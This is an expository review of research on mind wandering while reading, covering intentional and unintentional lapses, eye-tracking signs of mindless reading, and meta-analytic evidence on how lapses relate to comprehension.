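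Klimovich, Rouet and Richter (2026), in *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading*, asked about intention in three experiments. Participants read one text of about 1,050 words in their first language and another in a foreign language, one sentence at a time, with four probes in each. The table gives the rates that the results imply for a typical reader whose vocabulary was clearly weaker in the foreign language, along with the averages from Soemer and Schiefele:

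| Readers | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Soemer and Schiefele's students | 13% | 27% |
| French speakers reading French | 7% | 18% |
| French speakers reading English | 14% | 20% |
| English speakers reading English | 3% | 22% |
| English speakers reading German | 5% | 32% |
| German speakers reading German | 4% | 15% |
| German speakers reading French | 6% | 27% |

Unintentional lapses were more common in every case, but a sizeable minority were intentional. Readers' minds also wandered more in the foreign language. Klimovich and colleagues think the reason depends on how well people can follow the text. Readers who can follow it with effort, as the researchers believe the French speakers could, may decide that the effort isn't worth it, while those who can't follow it have unrelated thoughts whether they want them or not.

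The experiments give little support to the sensible idea that intentional and unintentional lapses take over at different levels of difficulty. Reading in the foreign language roughly doubled the odds of an intentional lapse in all three groups, though the increase was statistically significant only for the French speakers. It also reduced French and English speakers' grasp of what the text stated by about the same amount. The English speakers' drop was statistically significant partly because there were twice as many of them as French speakers. The results do show clearly that people drift more in a language they know less well.

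### Whether the two kinds have different causes

Evidence from simple attention tasks suggests that task difficulty affects intentional and unintentional mind wandering differently. In one experiment that Seli and colleagues describe, people reported more intentional mind wandering in an easy version of a task and more unintentional mind wandering in a difficult one. Presumably they felt free to think of other things when the task was easy, and lost control of their attention when it was hard.

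Robison and Unsworth gave 210 students three span tasks and three attention tasks, and asked them after each attention task how motivated and alert they were. Students reported unintentional mind wandering at 8% to 18% of probes, depending on the task, and intentional mind wandering at only 2% to 4%. In an analysis of all the measures together, lower capacity and lower alertness predicted unintentional mind wandering, while lower motivation predicted intentional mind wandering.

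The division looks less clear in reading. In Soemer and Schiefele's data, students with lower capacity reported more intentional and unintentional lapses, and the two correlations were about equally weak (−0.13 and −0.16, respectively). Earlier studies may have missed the link with intentional lapses because their participants reported so few of them. Soemer and Schiefele suggest that people with lower capacity find a text harder to piece together, so they more often decide to skip part of it or think about something less stressful.

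In Soemer and Schiefele's study, intentional and unintentional lapses of attention had similar links with lower comprehension (−0.28 and −0.24) when interest and capacity were held constant. Intentional lapses went with lower scores even though students could turn back to earlier pages whenever they liked, and might have chosen to drift during less important passages.

### Can a mind wander on purpose?

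Some researchers doubt that intentional mind wandering is possible, because mind wandering is usually defined as task-unrelated thought. D'Mello and Mills point to papers by Irving (2016) and by Murray and Krasich (2020) on this question. Suppose a reader stops thinking about a report and decides to plan the weekend instead. Planning the weekend is now their task, and their thoughts are related to it, so by this definition their mind is not wandering.

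The definition that Christoff and colleagues prefer requires wandering thoughts to be relatively free from deliberate constraint, so it also excludes someone who works methodically through train times and hotel prices.

One answer is that the task in the definition is reading the text, which the participant agreed to do and which the probe refers to. Thoughts about weekend plans are unrelated to that task even when they are deliberate. Seli and colleagues also separate the start of a lapse from its continuation, following Smallwood. A reader can deliberately stop attending and then let their thoughts wander, much as someone can decide to go for a stroll without choosing a route.

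The second answer does not cover the methodical planner, who has arguably changed tasks. But anyone measuring how much of a document a reader took in also has to count the time spent planning. Leaving out intentional lapses would lower the mind-wandering rate among Soemer and Schiefele's students from 40% to 27% without changing how much of the text they read.

### What instructions and pay could change

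If readers choose some of their lapses, they should choose fewer when they have a good reason to stay attentive. Clear instructions or better pay might therefore reduce intentional lapses much more than unintentional ones.

Robison and Unsworth's correlations partly support this, since motivation predicted only intentional lapses once they adjusted for alertness and the other measures. But before that adjustment, less motivated students reported more lapses of both kinds. Motivated students may have been more alert. The students also rated their motivation after each task, when they already knew how it had gone.

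Experiments that tried to change motivation fit the expectation less well. In the attention task Seli and colleagues used in 2019, motivating instructions reduced both intentional and unintentional lapses. D'Mello and Mills report that in a 2015 reading experiment, changing how much it mattered to understand the text had no detectable effect on mind wandering. The first result suggests that motivation can have a broader effect than expected, and the second suggests that motivation is not always easy to change.

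Motivation could plausibly affect unintentional lapses as well. In McVay and Kane's theory, unrelated thoughts arise automatically, and people must be both able and motivated to keep them out. Someone with a strong reason to read carefully may try harder to keep them out, even if they would never have let their mind wander on purpose. Motivated participants might also be less willing to admit to lapses, which would make incentives look more effective than they are.

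If incentives worked only on intentional lapses, though, removing every one would have eliminated about a third of the lapses among Soemer and Schiefele's students, and between an eighth and three tenths of those in first-language reading in Klimovich and colleagues' experiments. A checker who never chose to stop paying attention would still miss parts of the argument. People whose jobs depend on careful reading have more to lose by letting their minds wander than laboratory volunteers do, so they may already have fewer intentional lapses for extra pay to remove.

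## What the eyes do during mindless reading

Someone who is reading mindlessly still seems to an onlooker to be reading. Eye trackers, which use a camera to record gaze position up to a thousand times a second, can show whether the person's eye movements differ from those made during attentive reading.

### How the eyes move in attentive reading

Readers' eyes move across text in quick jumps, or *saccades*. Between jumps, the eyes pause on one spot, often for about a fifth to a quarter of a second, and the reader takes in text during these pauses, or *fixations*. Most saccades go forward, but *Missing the Joke* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2019) puts the share that go back to earlier text at about 10–15%. Readers often make these backward movements, or *regressions*, when something hasn't made sense.

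Readers also skip many words. They may recognise a short, common or predictable word at the edge of their vision while still looking at the one before it. At other times the eye overshoots a word, and the reader often jumps straight back to it.

Readers look longer at less common words, which researchers call the *word-frequency effect*. Steindorf and Rummel (2019), in *Do your eyes give you away?*, give the example of "vat", which takes longer to identify than the much more common "cat". Readers also look longer at long words.

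Researchers measure how long a reader looks at a word in several ways. Suppose a reader rests on "vat" for 200 milliseconds, shifts slightly within the word and rests for another 80, moves on, and later comes back for 150. The *first-fixation duration* is 200 milliseconds. The *gaze duration*, which covers all fixations before the eye first leaves the word, is 280, and the *total viewing time* is 430. The first two mostly reflect how hard the word is to recognise, while the total also reflects trouble fitting it into the sentence.

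### Thought or habit

Researchers disagree about what makes the eyes move on from a word. According to *cognitive-control* theories, the timing depends largely on the reader's progress in identifying the word. According to *oculomotor-control* theories, it depends mainly on the visual system, including how little of a line a person can see sharply at once, and on the control of the eye muscles. In this view, reading is closer to a practised rhythm, and understanding barely influences it from moment to moment.

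Some experiments test these theories by having people pretend to read meaningless lines made up entirely of the letter z. Their fixations are longer than in real reading, but supporters of both theories have claimed the results as evidence. It is also unclear what people are doing when they pretend to read.

Mindless reading is a more natural comparison because the words are real and readers aren't pretending to read. If thought controls the eyes, their movements should differ less between rare and common words once the reader is thinking about something else. Mind wandering should change very little if eye movements are controlled by habit.

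One weakness of the test is that skilled readers recognise words with little effort. Someone planning dinner while reading might still identify each word well enough to keep their eyes moving normally. Normal eye movements during a lapse would therefore not prove that habit alone was guiding the eyes.

### Four readers and one novel

Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler published an early test of this kind in 2010. Their pilot work had suggested that people's minds wander less when eye tracking is new to them and they have to stop for recalibration. They therefore studied a few people for long enough that the equipment would become routine. Four students read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 sessions of an hour each.

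As in the alcohol experiment, the students pressed a key whenever they caught a lapse and also answered probes every few minutes. On average, they answered 81% of comprehension questions correctly, caught themselves lapsing 22.5 times and reported a lapse at 9.3% of about 150 probes. They caught themselves only about once every 36 minutes, compared with once every eight minutes in the 2004 experiment by Schooler, Reichle and Halpern. The eye tracker may have kept them more attentive than usual.

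The researchers compared the students' eye movements before lapses with those before probes at which the students said they were on task. They made this comparison over six periods, from the last 2.5 seconds to the last two minutes.

Students looked at each word for longer before self-caught lapses than during attentive reading. This difference appeared in the four longest periods, all of ten seconds or more. It was weaker before probe-caught lapses and appeared only in some of the periods of 30 seconds or more.

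Reichle and colleagues concluded that lapses can last one or two minutes. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it. All six periods ended at the report, so a longer average over two minutes could come entirely from the last 30 seconds. An average also can't show whether a student's mind wandered the whole time or only on and off.

The students' eye movements also seemed less sensitive to the words. During attentive reading, gaze durations over a five-second period depended on how long and how common the words were. In the five seconds before a self-caught lapse, neither property had a detectable effect.

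The students gave about 550 on-task reports but had only 90 self-caught and 53 probe-caught lapses, so effects are harder to detect in the lapse data. Over the two minutes before probe-caught lapses, the estimated effect of word frequency on gaze duration was larger than in attentive reading. The evidence for reduced sensitivity therefore comes mainly from the last few seconds before a report.

Students' eye movements were most erratic in the 2.5 seconds before they caught themselves mind wandering. They looked at fewer words, made fewer regressions and looked away from the text more often. Reichle and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of the lapse may have drawn attention away from reading, or that the odd eye movements may have helped students notice it. A simpler possibility is that some students were already looking for the key they had to press to report the lapse.

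Differences in the text probably do not explain the findings. The words students read before lapses were mostly similar in length and frequency to those they read before on-task reports. In the two minutes after a report, the students' eye movements no longer differed significantly between the two cases.

The experiment had only four readers, and two of them supplied 39 of the 53 probe-caught lapses, so the averages depend heavily on their habits. The researchers also tested seven measures over six periods, which makes 42 comparisons, and about two would be significant by chance if lapses had no effect. The experiment is reasonable evidence that eye movements can change during a lapse, but it gives a poor estimate of how much they change in most people.

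### Other experiments, other signs

Other researchers tested more people but often found different signs of mindless reading. Steindorf and Rummel compared five experiments, including the one with *Sense and Sensibility*, and found little agreement on which measures changed or in which direction.

Smilek, Carriere and Cheyne reported in 2010 that people blinked more in the five seconds before they reported mind wandering. The 12 people in their analysis read two passages from Bill Bryson's *A Short History of Nearly Everything* and answered 20 probes. They also made fewer fixations when their minds wandered, but the fixations were not longer. Smilek and colleagues suggested that blinking could physically reduce how much a person takes in from the page.

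In 2015, Frank and colleagues also found more blinking during lapses among 29 young adults who read chapters of *War and Peace*. However, only about half the participants showed the effect, and Frank and colleagues advised against using blinks as a marker.

Uzzaman and Joordens had 22 people read 16 pages of the same novel, with a probe every two or three minutes. In *The eyes know what you are thinking* (2011), they reported that lapses brought fewer and shorter regressions within words, the small backward eye movements an attentive reader makes to reread part of a word. The number and length of fixations did not change reliably.

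Foulsham, Farley and Kingstone (2013), in *Mind wandering in sentence reading*, controlled the text more closely. They gave people 120 separate sentences, 48 of which contained a word chosen for being rare or common. During lapses, the 26 people in the analysis read more slowly and made longer fixations. They also stopped looking longer at the rare words than at the common ones on the first pass, a change that the cognitive-control theories predict. But people may read unconnected sentences differently from a report or a novel.

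Steindorf and Rummel tried to settle these disagreements with a much larger, preregistered experiment. They analyzed data from 107 people who read two chapters of Oliver Sacks's *Musicophilia* in German. They embedded ten target sentences in the text, each containing a rare or common word. A probe appeared when a reader finished a target sentence and looked at the start of the next one. This let the researchers compare the same sentences across people while everyone read connected text.

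| Average per target sentence | On task | Mind wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 9.53 seconds | 9.95 seconds |
| Fixations | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| First fixation on a word | 198 ms | 206 ms |
| Blinks | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Regressions to earlier words | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Regressions within a word | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. People slowed down by about 4% when their minds wandered, but they did not blink more or look back less. The result for regressions within words is less certain, because the eye tracker may have missed very small movements.

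Even the significant differences were modest. Steindorf and Rummel tested the six measures separately, and only the number of fixations would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. The average first fixation was about seven milliseconds longer during lapses, but the standard deviation was more than 30 milliseconds. If the averages follow a bell curve, a random sentence read mindlessly would have a longer average first fixation than a random sentence read attentively only about 56% of the time.

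People whose minds wandered still tended to look longer at rare words than at common ones. This word-frequency effect looked smaller during lapses on several measures, but the reduction was significant only for the number of fixations on the target word.

Some of the disagreement over the number of fixations may come from how researchers count them. Smilek and colleagues counted fixations over five seconds, and a person who blinks more has less of that time to fixate. Foulsham and colleagues counted them over a whole sentence, so a slower reader had time to make more. Steindorf and Rummel's averages work out at about 3.5 fixations a second during both attentive reading and lapses. Their readers made more fixations during lapses because they spent longer on the sentence.

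### Pooling the results

Mézière and colleagues combined the available evidence in their 2025 meta-analysis. They found 16 usable datasets and calculated the average effect of mind wandering on 11 measures. They expressed most effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the table, a positive number means a higher value during mind wandering:

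| Measure | Datasets | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words skipped | 7 | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Fixations per word | 4 | −0.90 | −1.50 to −0.30 |
| Average fixation duration | 6 | 0.41 | −0.11 to 0.92 |
| Average saccade length | 6 | −0.24 | −0.60 to 0.11 |
| Time to read the passage | 3 | 0.23 | −0.06 to 0.52 |
| Regressions between words | 5 | 0.15 | −0.16 to 0.46 |
| First-fixation duration | 6 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.27 |
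| Total viewing time per word | 7 | −0.07 | −0.24 to 0.10 |
| Gaze duration | 8 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Fixations in the whole passage or period | 6 | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.22 |
| Blinks | 7 | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. During lapses, people skipped more words, meaning they never looked at them, and made fewer fixations on each word. For skipping, the researchers used a related measure designed for proportions. On that scale, an effect of 0.24 would mean that someone who normally skips 30% of words skips about 41% during a lapse.

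The effect on fixations per word is the largest in the table but also one of the least certain. Mézière and colleagues attribute 89% of the variation in results to real differences between datasets rather than chance. Two of the four datasets come from a study of children by Nguyen and colleagues, in which experts decided who was reading mindlessly by looking at plots of the children's eye movements, so differences in eye movements were to be expected. For the third, Schad and colleagues defined a lapse as overlooking an error in the text. Only the fourth, from Mézière's own laboratory, relied on readers' reports of what they were thinking.

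The finding on skipping is based on more datasets, with more consistent results, but these include the same three datasets. More skipping is therefore a promising but not established sign of mind wandering.

Longer fixations, the best-known sign of mindless reading, did not reach significance. The estimated effect of 0.41 is larger than the effect for skipping, but its interval runs from slightly below zero to a large increase, so more data could easily confirm it. The evidence is stronger for gaze duration, the time people spend looking at a word on the first pass, because its narrow interval rules out all but a small average change. Fixations could be longer during lapses with little change in gaze duration if people also fixate each word fewer times.

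The pooled figures may also hide real effects. Some researchers analysed the last few seconds before a probe, while others analysed a whole passage. When a team had tried several periods, Mézière and colleagues averaged the results. If a lapse began halfway through a period, the attentive half would dilute any difference.

In *The Eye–Mind Wandering Link*, Faber, Krasich and colleagues conclude that no single pattern of gaze marks mind wandering in every task. They tracked the eyes of 132 people during seven six-minute tasks, including reading, studying pictures of streets and watching a film. When people had to look all over the screen, as in reading, they made fewer fixations while their minds wandered. When the task kept their eyes near the centre, their gaze became more exploratory during mind wandering. Mind wandering had no reliable link with eye movements during the film.

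### Which words readers skip

Extra skipping would matter little if readers skipped only words such as "the" and "of". To find out which words they skipped, Mézière and colleagues analysed data from 56 Finnish speakers who read passages from Siri Hustvedt's novel *Memories of the Future* for about two hours. After 30 of the paragraphs, the readers answered a questionnaire, which first asked them to rate how far they had been on task from 1 to 4. The researchers counted a 1 or 2 as mind wandering.

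The published model implies these chances that a reader would never look at a word:

| Length of word | On task | Mind wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 letters | 25% | 27% |
| 10 letters | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 15 letters | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Readers still skipped short words far more often than long ones during lapses, but the difference was smaller. The difference between common and rare words also shrank. Lapses raised the odds of skipping by about 20% for very common words and about 75% for rare ones. Rare and long words are the worst ones to miss, since they are harder to guess from their surroundings. But even during lapses, readers looked at nearly all of the long words.

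Mézière and colleagues also suggest that inattentive readers fail to correct eye-movement errors. Attentive readers who overshoot a word often go straight back to it, but readers who are thinking about something else may not notice that they missed anything. The evidence for this is thin. In the direct test of regressions to skipped words, the difference was significant only for words of about 15 letters. In a companion analysis, the published numbers appear to show the opposite of what the researchers describe.

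Zhang and colleagues tested a different reason to look back. They used short jokes whose last word forces the reader to reinterpret what came before, as when a woman reads so much about the dangers of smoking that she gives up reading. Each joke also had an unfunny version with a different ending. The 47 students in the first experiment and 40 in the second read these texts among hundreds of ordinary ones and answered a probe after each joke or unfunny version.

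When students were on task, they looked back more from the punchlines than from the ordinary endings. In the first experiment, this difference disappeared during unintentional mind wandering. Zhang and colleagues report that the second experiment replicated the result, but its figures give only weak support. The estimated increase in looking back was almost as large during unintentional mind wandering as during attentive reading (0.32 versus 0.36 on the model's logarithmic scale). Students also skipped more endings while mind wandering in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second.

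Zhang and colleagues then combined the two experiments to see whether lapses weakened the effect of word frequency on how people read the endings. The effect on gaze duration did not change significantly, and the effect on skipping weakened only during intentional lapses. This fits Fabry and Kukkonen's suggestion that a reader can keep processing individual words without putting them together. It counts against the idea that misunderstanding during a lapse always starts with a failure to recognise words, although one word at the end of each text is limited evidence of how someone is reading.

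### How far the eyes carry on

*Eye Movements Reveal Readers’ Wandering Minds*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the 2010 experiment, reports that readers' eyes keep moving when their minds wander, but differently than during attentive reading. The first claim is well supported. People whose minds have wandered continue along the lines at roughly their usual speed and still look at most long words. In most of the data, they also look longer at rare words.

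During mindless reading, eye movements probably become somewhat less responsive to the text on average, but the differences are small and vary from one experiment to another. Nobody has found a single measure that reliably distinguishes attentive from mindless reading, which is partly why researchers have turned to automatic detectors that combine many measures.

The most likely explanation for these results is that practised readers can recognise many words while thinking about something else, and that this is enough to keep their eyes moving. This view falls between the two extremes in the debate over what controls the eyes. Habit alone would not explain why lapses in attention seem to have weakened the influence of rare and long words in several experiments, and eye movements would break down much more than they do if reading required full attention.

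An employer therefore could not confirm that someone had read a contract just by tracking their eyes. Their eyes could have passed over every line even if their attention had lapsed for a long stretch. The eye-tracking record would be more informative if it showed that they had never looked at one of the clauses.

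## The cost to comprehension

Readers whose eyes keep moving while their attention lapses still take in some of the words. How much their comprehension suffers depends on what they do with those words and on whether a later part of the text relies on the passage they only half read.

### From half-read words to a missed conclusion

The best-known account of how mind wandering impairs comprehension is the *cascade model of inattention*, which Smallwood set out in *Mind‐wandering While Reading* (2011). In this model, decoupling attention from the text weakens the processing of words, which in turn weakens the propositions and the situation model that readers build from them.

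Suppose someone is checking a contract. A clause on page 3 ends a software licence if the customer's company changes hands, and page 40 mentions that the company is about to be sold. The checker thinks about dinner while reading page 3. According to the model, the damage then spreads:

1. The checker processes the words less fully. Their eyes pass over "change of ownership", but they hardly register what it means.
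2. They don't combine the words into a proposition, so they miss the fact that a sale would end the licence.
3. Their situation model lacks that fact. On page 40 they have nothing to connect the sale to, and they don't realise that the company will lose its software.

The checker could read page 40 with complete attention and still miss the problem.

D'Mello and Mills propose a loop in which poor comprehension leads to further lapses of attention. If the following pages keep referring to the end of the licence, they will make less sense to this checker, who will find it harder to stay attentive. Further lapses will then leave more facts out of the situation model.

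The evidence for the first step is mixed. According to Mézière and colleagues, the model predicts that readers become less sensitive to properties of words, such as how common they are. D'Mello and Mills cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people revealed a text one word at a time. During lapses, the time they spent on a word no longer depended on these properties. In eye-movement studies, this change is smaller and less consistent.

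Dixon and Li (2013), in *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, argue that readers can divide their attention unevenly between recognising words, working out what sentences mean and building a situation model. A lapse in attention might therefore disrupt the other two while barely affecting word recognition. The checker would then understand each word of the clause on page 3 without taking in what the clause does.

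Dixon and Li cite evidence that people forget exact wording fastest, stated facts more slowly and the situation model most slowly. Testing whether readers recognise a sentence they have just seen could therefore fail to reveal a lapse that mainly disrupted the situation model, even if they could not later explain how the sentence fitted into the argument.

### A lapse at the wrong moment

Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler (2008) tested whether a lapse at one point in a story prevents an inference later on. Their text, according to Fabry and Kukkonen, was Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes story *The Red-Headed League*. In it, a pawnbroker's assistant works for half the usual wage and spends much of his time in the cellar. A mysterious league pays the pawnbroker to spend his mornings elsewhere, copying out an encyclopaedia. Holmes works out that the assistant is a notorious criminal who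 is tunnelling from the cellar to a nearby bank. A reader has to connect clues from different parts of the story to work this out before Holmes explains it.

The experiment had 72 readers and used about 5,000 words of text. Probes interrupted the readers at points that included the clues to the villain's identity, and the researchers distinguished zoning out from tuning out. Readers whose minds had wandered when the clues appeared were less able to identify the villain. The cascade model predicts this, because a reader who misses a clue can't use it later, even if they are paying attention by then.

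The timing of lapses matters as much as their number. Two readers might each drift for a minute, one during a description of a street and the other during a clue. They would have the same lapse rate, but only the second would be likely to have trouble following the plot.

Whether readers noticed their lapses also mattered. Trasmundi and Toro quote the paper's finding that zoning out reliably predicted poorer comprehension, while tuning out did not. They object that the study tested a narrow kind of reading, because the display showed one word at a time and prevented readers from looking back. This objection is strongest for lapses that readers notice, because in ordinary reading they could reread what they missed.

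The researchers chose where to put the probes but couldn't control who would be inattentive when one appeared, so the experiment can't rule out that some readers' minds wandered because they had already lost track of the story.

### Slowing down in the right places

Mills and colleagues (2017) looked for a sign of impaired comprehension while people were still reading. Attentive readers should slow down when a paragraph is difficult and speed up when it is easy, a match they called *cognitive coupling*. Cognitive decoupling concerns integrating ideas and drawing inferences, whereas perceptual decoupling concerns basic processes such as identifying words.

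Imagine two people who read the same four paragraphs in four minutes:

| Paragraph | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Hard | 80 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Easy | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Hard | 80 seconds | 60 seconds |

Two readers can spend the same total time on a text even though only one of them reads more slowly where the text is harder. The other may be reading at a steady pace while thinking about something else.

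D'Mello and Mills report that a poor match between reading time and text difficulty predicted mind wandering even after they accounted for overall reading time. The match also statistically explained part of the link between mind wandering and comprehension. This suggests that mind wandering may lower comprehension partly because readers stop giving difficult passages the extra effort they need.

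An even pace doesn't prove that attention lapsed, though. A lawyer may read a standard legal clause as quickly as the sentence before it because she doesn't find it difficult. The statistical result also doesn't establish the order of events, since a reader who can't follow a hard paragraph may give up on it early, before their mind starts to wander.

### How strong the link is

Three meta-analyses have found that people who lapse more while reading understand less of what they read, as would be expected if lapses damage comprehension. Their estimates of the strength of this correlation differ.

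D'Mello and Mills combined 21 results on reading from an earlier meta-analysis by Randall and colleagues with 25 from D'Mello's own laboratory, for a total of about 2,800 people. In *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension* (2022), Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues systematically searched the published literature and pooled 73 correlations from 25 articles, with 3,926 people. The third meta-analysis, *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022), covered learning tasks more generally and found that students were off task about 30% of the time.

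Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in comprehension that it accounts for:

| Estimate | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| D'Mello and Mills, all results | −0.31 | 10% |
| D'Mello and Mills, adjusted for missing studies | −0.28 | 8% |
| Bonifacci and colleagues, all results | −0.21 | 4% |
| Bonifacci and colleagues, thought probes only | −0.23 | 5% |
| Bonifacci and colleagues, adjusted for missing studies | −0.25 | 6% |
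| *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* | −0.27 | 7% |

The 95% interval for the highest estimate runs from −0.35 to −0.26, which excludes the −0.21 that Bonifacci and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from how the underlying studies measured mind wandering. Six of the 73 correlations came from questionnaires about how often people's minds wander in daily life, and these had almost no link with comprehension, which pulls the average towards zero.

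D'Mello and Mills did not search the literature systematically, so their result depends more on which studies they happened to include. Results from their own laboratory averaged −0.27, compared with −0.39 for those from the earlier meta-analysis, so their laboratory's results did not inflate the estimate. D'Mello and Mills suggest that differences in participants, texts, instructions and comprehension tests could explain the gap.

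Both teams also used *trim and fill* to adjust for studies that may be missing because they were never published. This method assumes that results should scatter evenly around the true value, and it adds imaginary studies where the scatter is thin. D'Mello and Mills added six studies, which weakened their estimate, while Bonifacci and colleagues added 13, which strengthened theirs. Journals seldom reject results for being too strong, so the uneven scatter in Bonifacci and colleagues' larger collection probably has another cause, perhaps the questionnaires that showed no link.

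After these adjustments, the two estimates agree closely, at −0.28 (interval −0.33 to −0.22) and −0.25 (−0.29 to −0.21). They are not independent, however, because Bonifacci and colleagues also included many studies from D'Mello's laboratory. A correlation of about −0.25 is a reasonable working figure for reading. The average of −0.27 for educational activities is close to this, although it includes other kinds of learning.

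A correlation of this size is too weak to predict an individual reader's score well. If two people read the same text, the one who lapsed more would have the lower score only about 58% of the time, assuming that lapses and scores both follow a bell curve.

Lapse rates account for 6% of the variation in test scores between people, which is different from the share of understanding a person loses during a lapse. People's scores also vary with their vocabulary, prior knowledge and skill at taking tests. If lapse rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and test scores one of 16 points, a correlation of −0.25 would mean that each additional percentage point of lapsing went with a score 0.25 × 16 ÷ 20 = 0.2 points lower. On a straight-line projection, a person who lapsed throughout would score 20 points lower than someone who never did.

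Measurement error also makes the observed correlation weaker than the underlying one. Researchers can estimate the underlying correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the probes and the test both had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation would strengthen from −0.25 to −0.36, and the share of variation explained would rise from 6% to about 13%.

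### Whether lapses cause the loss

Some of the correlation probably arises because poor comprehension causes lapses. In the experiment with original and simplified versions of eight test passages, the researchers assigned the versions, and readers' minds wandered more during the harder ones. Bonifacci and colleagues report that people with reading disorders mind-wander more when they read for themselves than when software reads the text aloud. Decoding words may take up capacity they would otherwise use to stay attentive.

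A third factor could also affect both. An interested reader may concentrate better and also know more about the subject. Working memory is linked to both lapses and comprehension. Bonifacci and colleagues compare the relationship to a swing with comprehension at one end and mind wandering at the other. Shared influences such as interest, working memory and text difficulty tip it one way or the other. Other influences act mainly at one end. For example, mood mainly affects mind wandering, and vocabulary mainly affects comprehension.

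Bonifacci and colleagues base this partly on their finding that interest, working memory, and the length and difficulty of the text did not significantly change the strength of the correlation. That is weak evidence against a causal effect, because the correlation would be just as steady if every lapse reduced comprehension by about the same amount in any text. They also had very little data on difficulty, which was available for only four of the 73 correlations. They present the swing as a complement to the cascade model and acknowledge that researchers have yet to document the causal pathways.

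The probes themselves may create some of the link between mind wandering and comprehension. Dixon and Li had students read a difficult introduction to a seventeenth-century cookbook, one word at a time, with a probe after each of its eight sections. Some students also had to press a different key whenever a word contained the letter *e*. Among students who only read, those who reported being on task did better on multiple-choice questions and, in a second experiment, at recalling the text. Among students who also looked for the letter, those who reported being on task recalled the text better but did no better on the multiple-choice questions.

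Dixon and Li suggest that people answer a probe by checking their working memory, and say they were on task if they find the text there. Their answer would then depend partly on how well they had been following the text, so it would correlate with comprehension even if mind wandering did no harm. The first experiment had only nine students in each group, so its pattern may be due to chance, but answers could depend on comprehension in this way in any study that uses probes.

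#### Experiments that bring on lapses

The most direct test of causation is to make some people lapse more and see whether they understand less. The manipulation must not affect comprehension in any other way, which is hard to arrange. In the Sherlock Holmes experiment by Steindorf and colleagues, noise increased mind wandering, and *Demotivated, but still attentive* reports that it also reduced comprehension. But noise makes words harder to see or hear, so it could reduce comprehension even in people who never lapse.

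A 2015 study by Kopp and colleagues provides the best experimental evidence here that lapses reduce comprehension, because directing readers' attention to their current concerns made their minds wander more without making the text any harder. According to D'Mello and Mills, mind wandering statistically accounted for the study's effect on comprehension. However, thinking about those concerns might also make people hurry or care less about the text.

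D'Mello and Mills also report that in the Comic Sans experiment by Faber and colleagues, the typeface affected comprehension indirectly, through mind wandering. But *Demotivated, but still attentive* points out that the typeface did not change comprehension scores overall, and in the replication it changed neither lapses nor comprehension. An analysis can find an indirect effect without an overall one, but this result now adds little evidence that lapses cause the loss of comprehension.

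#### Comparing passages within a text

Researchers can also compare how well each reader remembers passages they read attentively and passages where their mind wandered. This largely removes the effect of stable differences between readers, such as vocabulary. The probes must fall at the passages that the questions cover. Steindorf and colleagues placed 12 of their 18 probes at events covered by a later question. A probe might appear just after the characters had met somewhere, and the question would ask where they met.

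The experiment with original and simplified passages had a similar design, with a probe at each sentence that contained the answer to a question. When readers had drifted during that sentence, their odds of answering correctly were about a third lower. In the harder versions, the odds fell by almost half, so a reader with a 60% chance of answering correctly after reading attentively would have about a 45% chance after a lapse. In the easier versions, the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant.

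This comparison is more informative than a correlation between people's overall scores. The analysis accounted for differences between readers and between sentences, but it didn't completely separate the effect of a reader's own lapses from the lower scores of people whose minds wander often. It also can't rule out that a confusing sentence caused both the lapse and the wrong answer, which could partly explain why lapses appeared to harm comprehension more in the harder versions.

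The matched questions and the experiment on current concerns together make it likely that lapses reduce comprehension. There is also good evidence that poor comprehension leads to lapses, so the correlation of −0.25 probably reflects both effects. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests taken straight after reading. D'Mello and Mills note that the effects on longer-term memory, and on people's ability to use what they read, still need research.

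### Lapses that cost little

In early experiments, Schooler and his co-workers found that readers with more probe-caught lapses understood less, but the number of self-caught lapses was not linked to comprehension. This is probably because a high self-caught count can mean either that a reader drifts often, which should lower comprehension, or that they notice lapses quickly, which should protect it.

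Bonifacci and colleagues found that the link with comprehension did not differ significantly between lapses caught by probes and lapses that readers reported on their own. But only two of their 73 correlations were for self-caught lapses, and the margin of error was about ±0.21. Their data are therefore compatible with self-caught lapses having almost no link with comprehension, or one twice as strong as that of probe-caught lapses.

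Tuning out seemed harmless in the detective-story experiment, but it is harder to argue that readers made up for what they missed, because they couldn't look back. Perhaps readers who knew they had drifted still followed the story to some extent, or returned to it sooner. Tuning out may also have done some harm that the experiment was too small to detect. Deliberate drifting isn't necessarily safe either, since intentional lapses were also associated with lower scores in Soemer and Schiefele's study.

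People can also stop paying attention without thinking about anything else. The paper *Mind-blanking* reports experiments in which mind wandering impaired reading comprehension but a blank mind did not. One possible reason is that people whose minds go blank stop reading and later pick up where they left off, while people thinking about something else may keep turning pages. If so, a checker is less likely to miss something by pausing than by continuing to move their eyes over the text without paying attention.

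Lapses also vary in depth. UC Santa Barbara describes two experiments in which Shivang Shelat and colleagues used pictures instead of text. People were less likely to recognise images they had seen while their minds were wandering. People who drew scenes from memory left out more details the deeper their minds had wandered. The results may differ for text, because a half-attentive reader can sometimes guess what a sentence said.

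Mind wandering might even help some people understand what they read. In an earlier study of eighth-graders by Soemer and others, pupils who reported more mind wandering in daily life also reported more of it while reading, which was associated with poorer comprehension. Yet these pupils understood the texts better overall (a correlation of 0.33). The researchers suspected that some of them habitually explored ideas and did the same with the content of the text.

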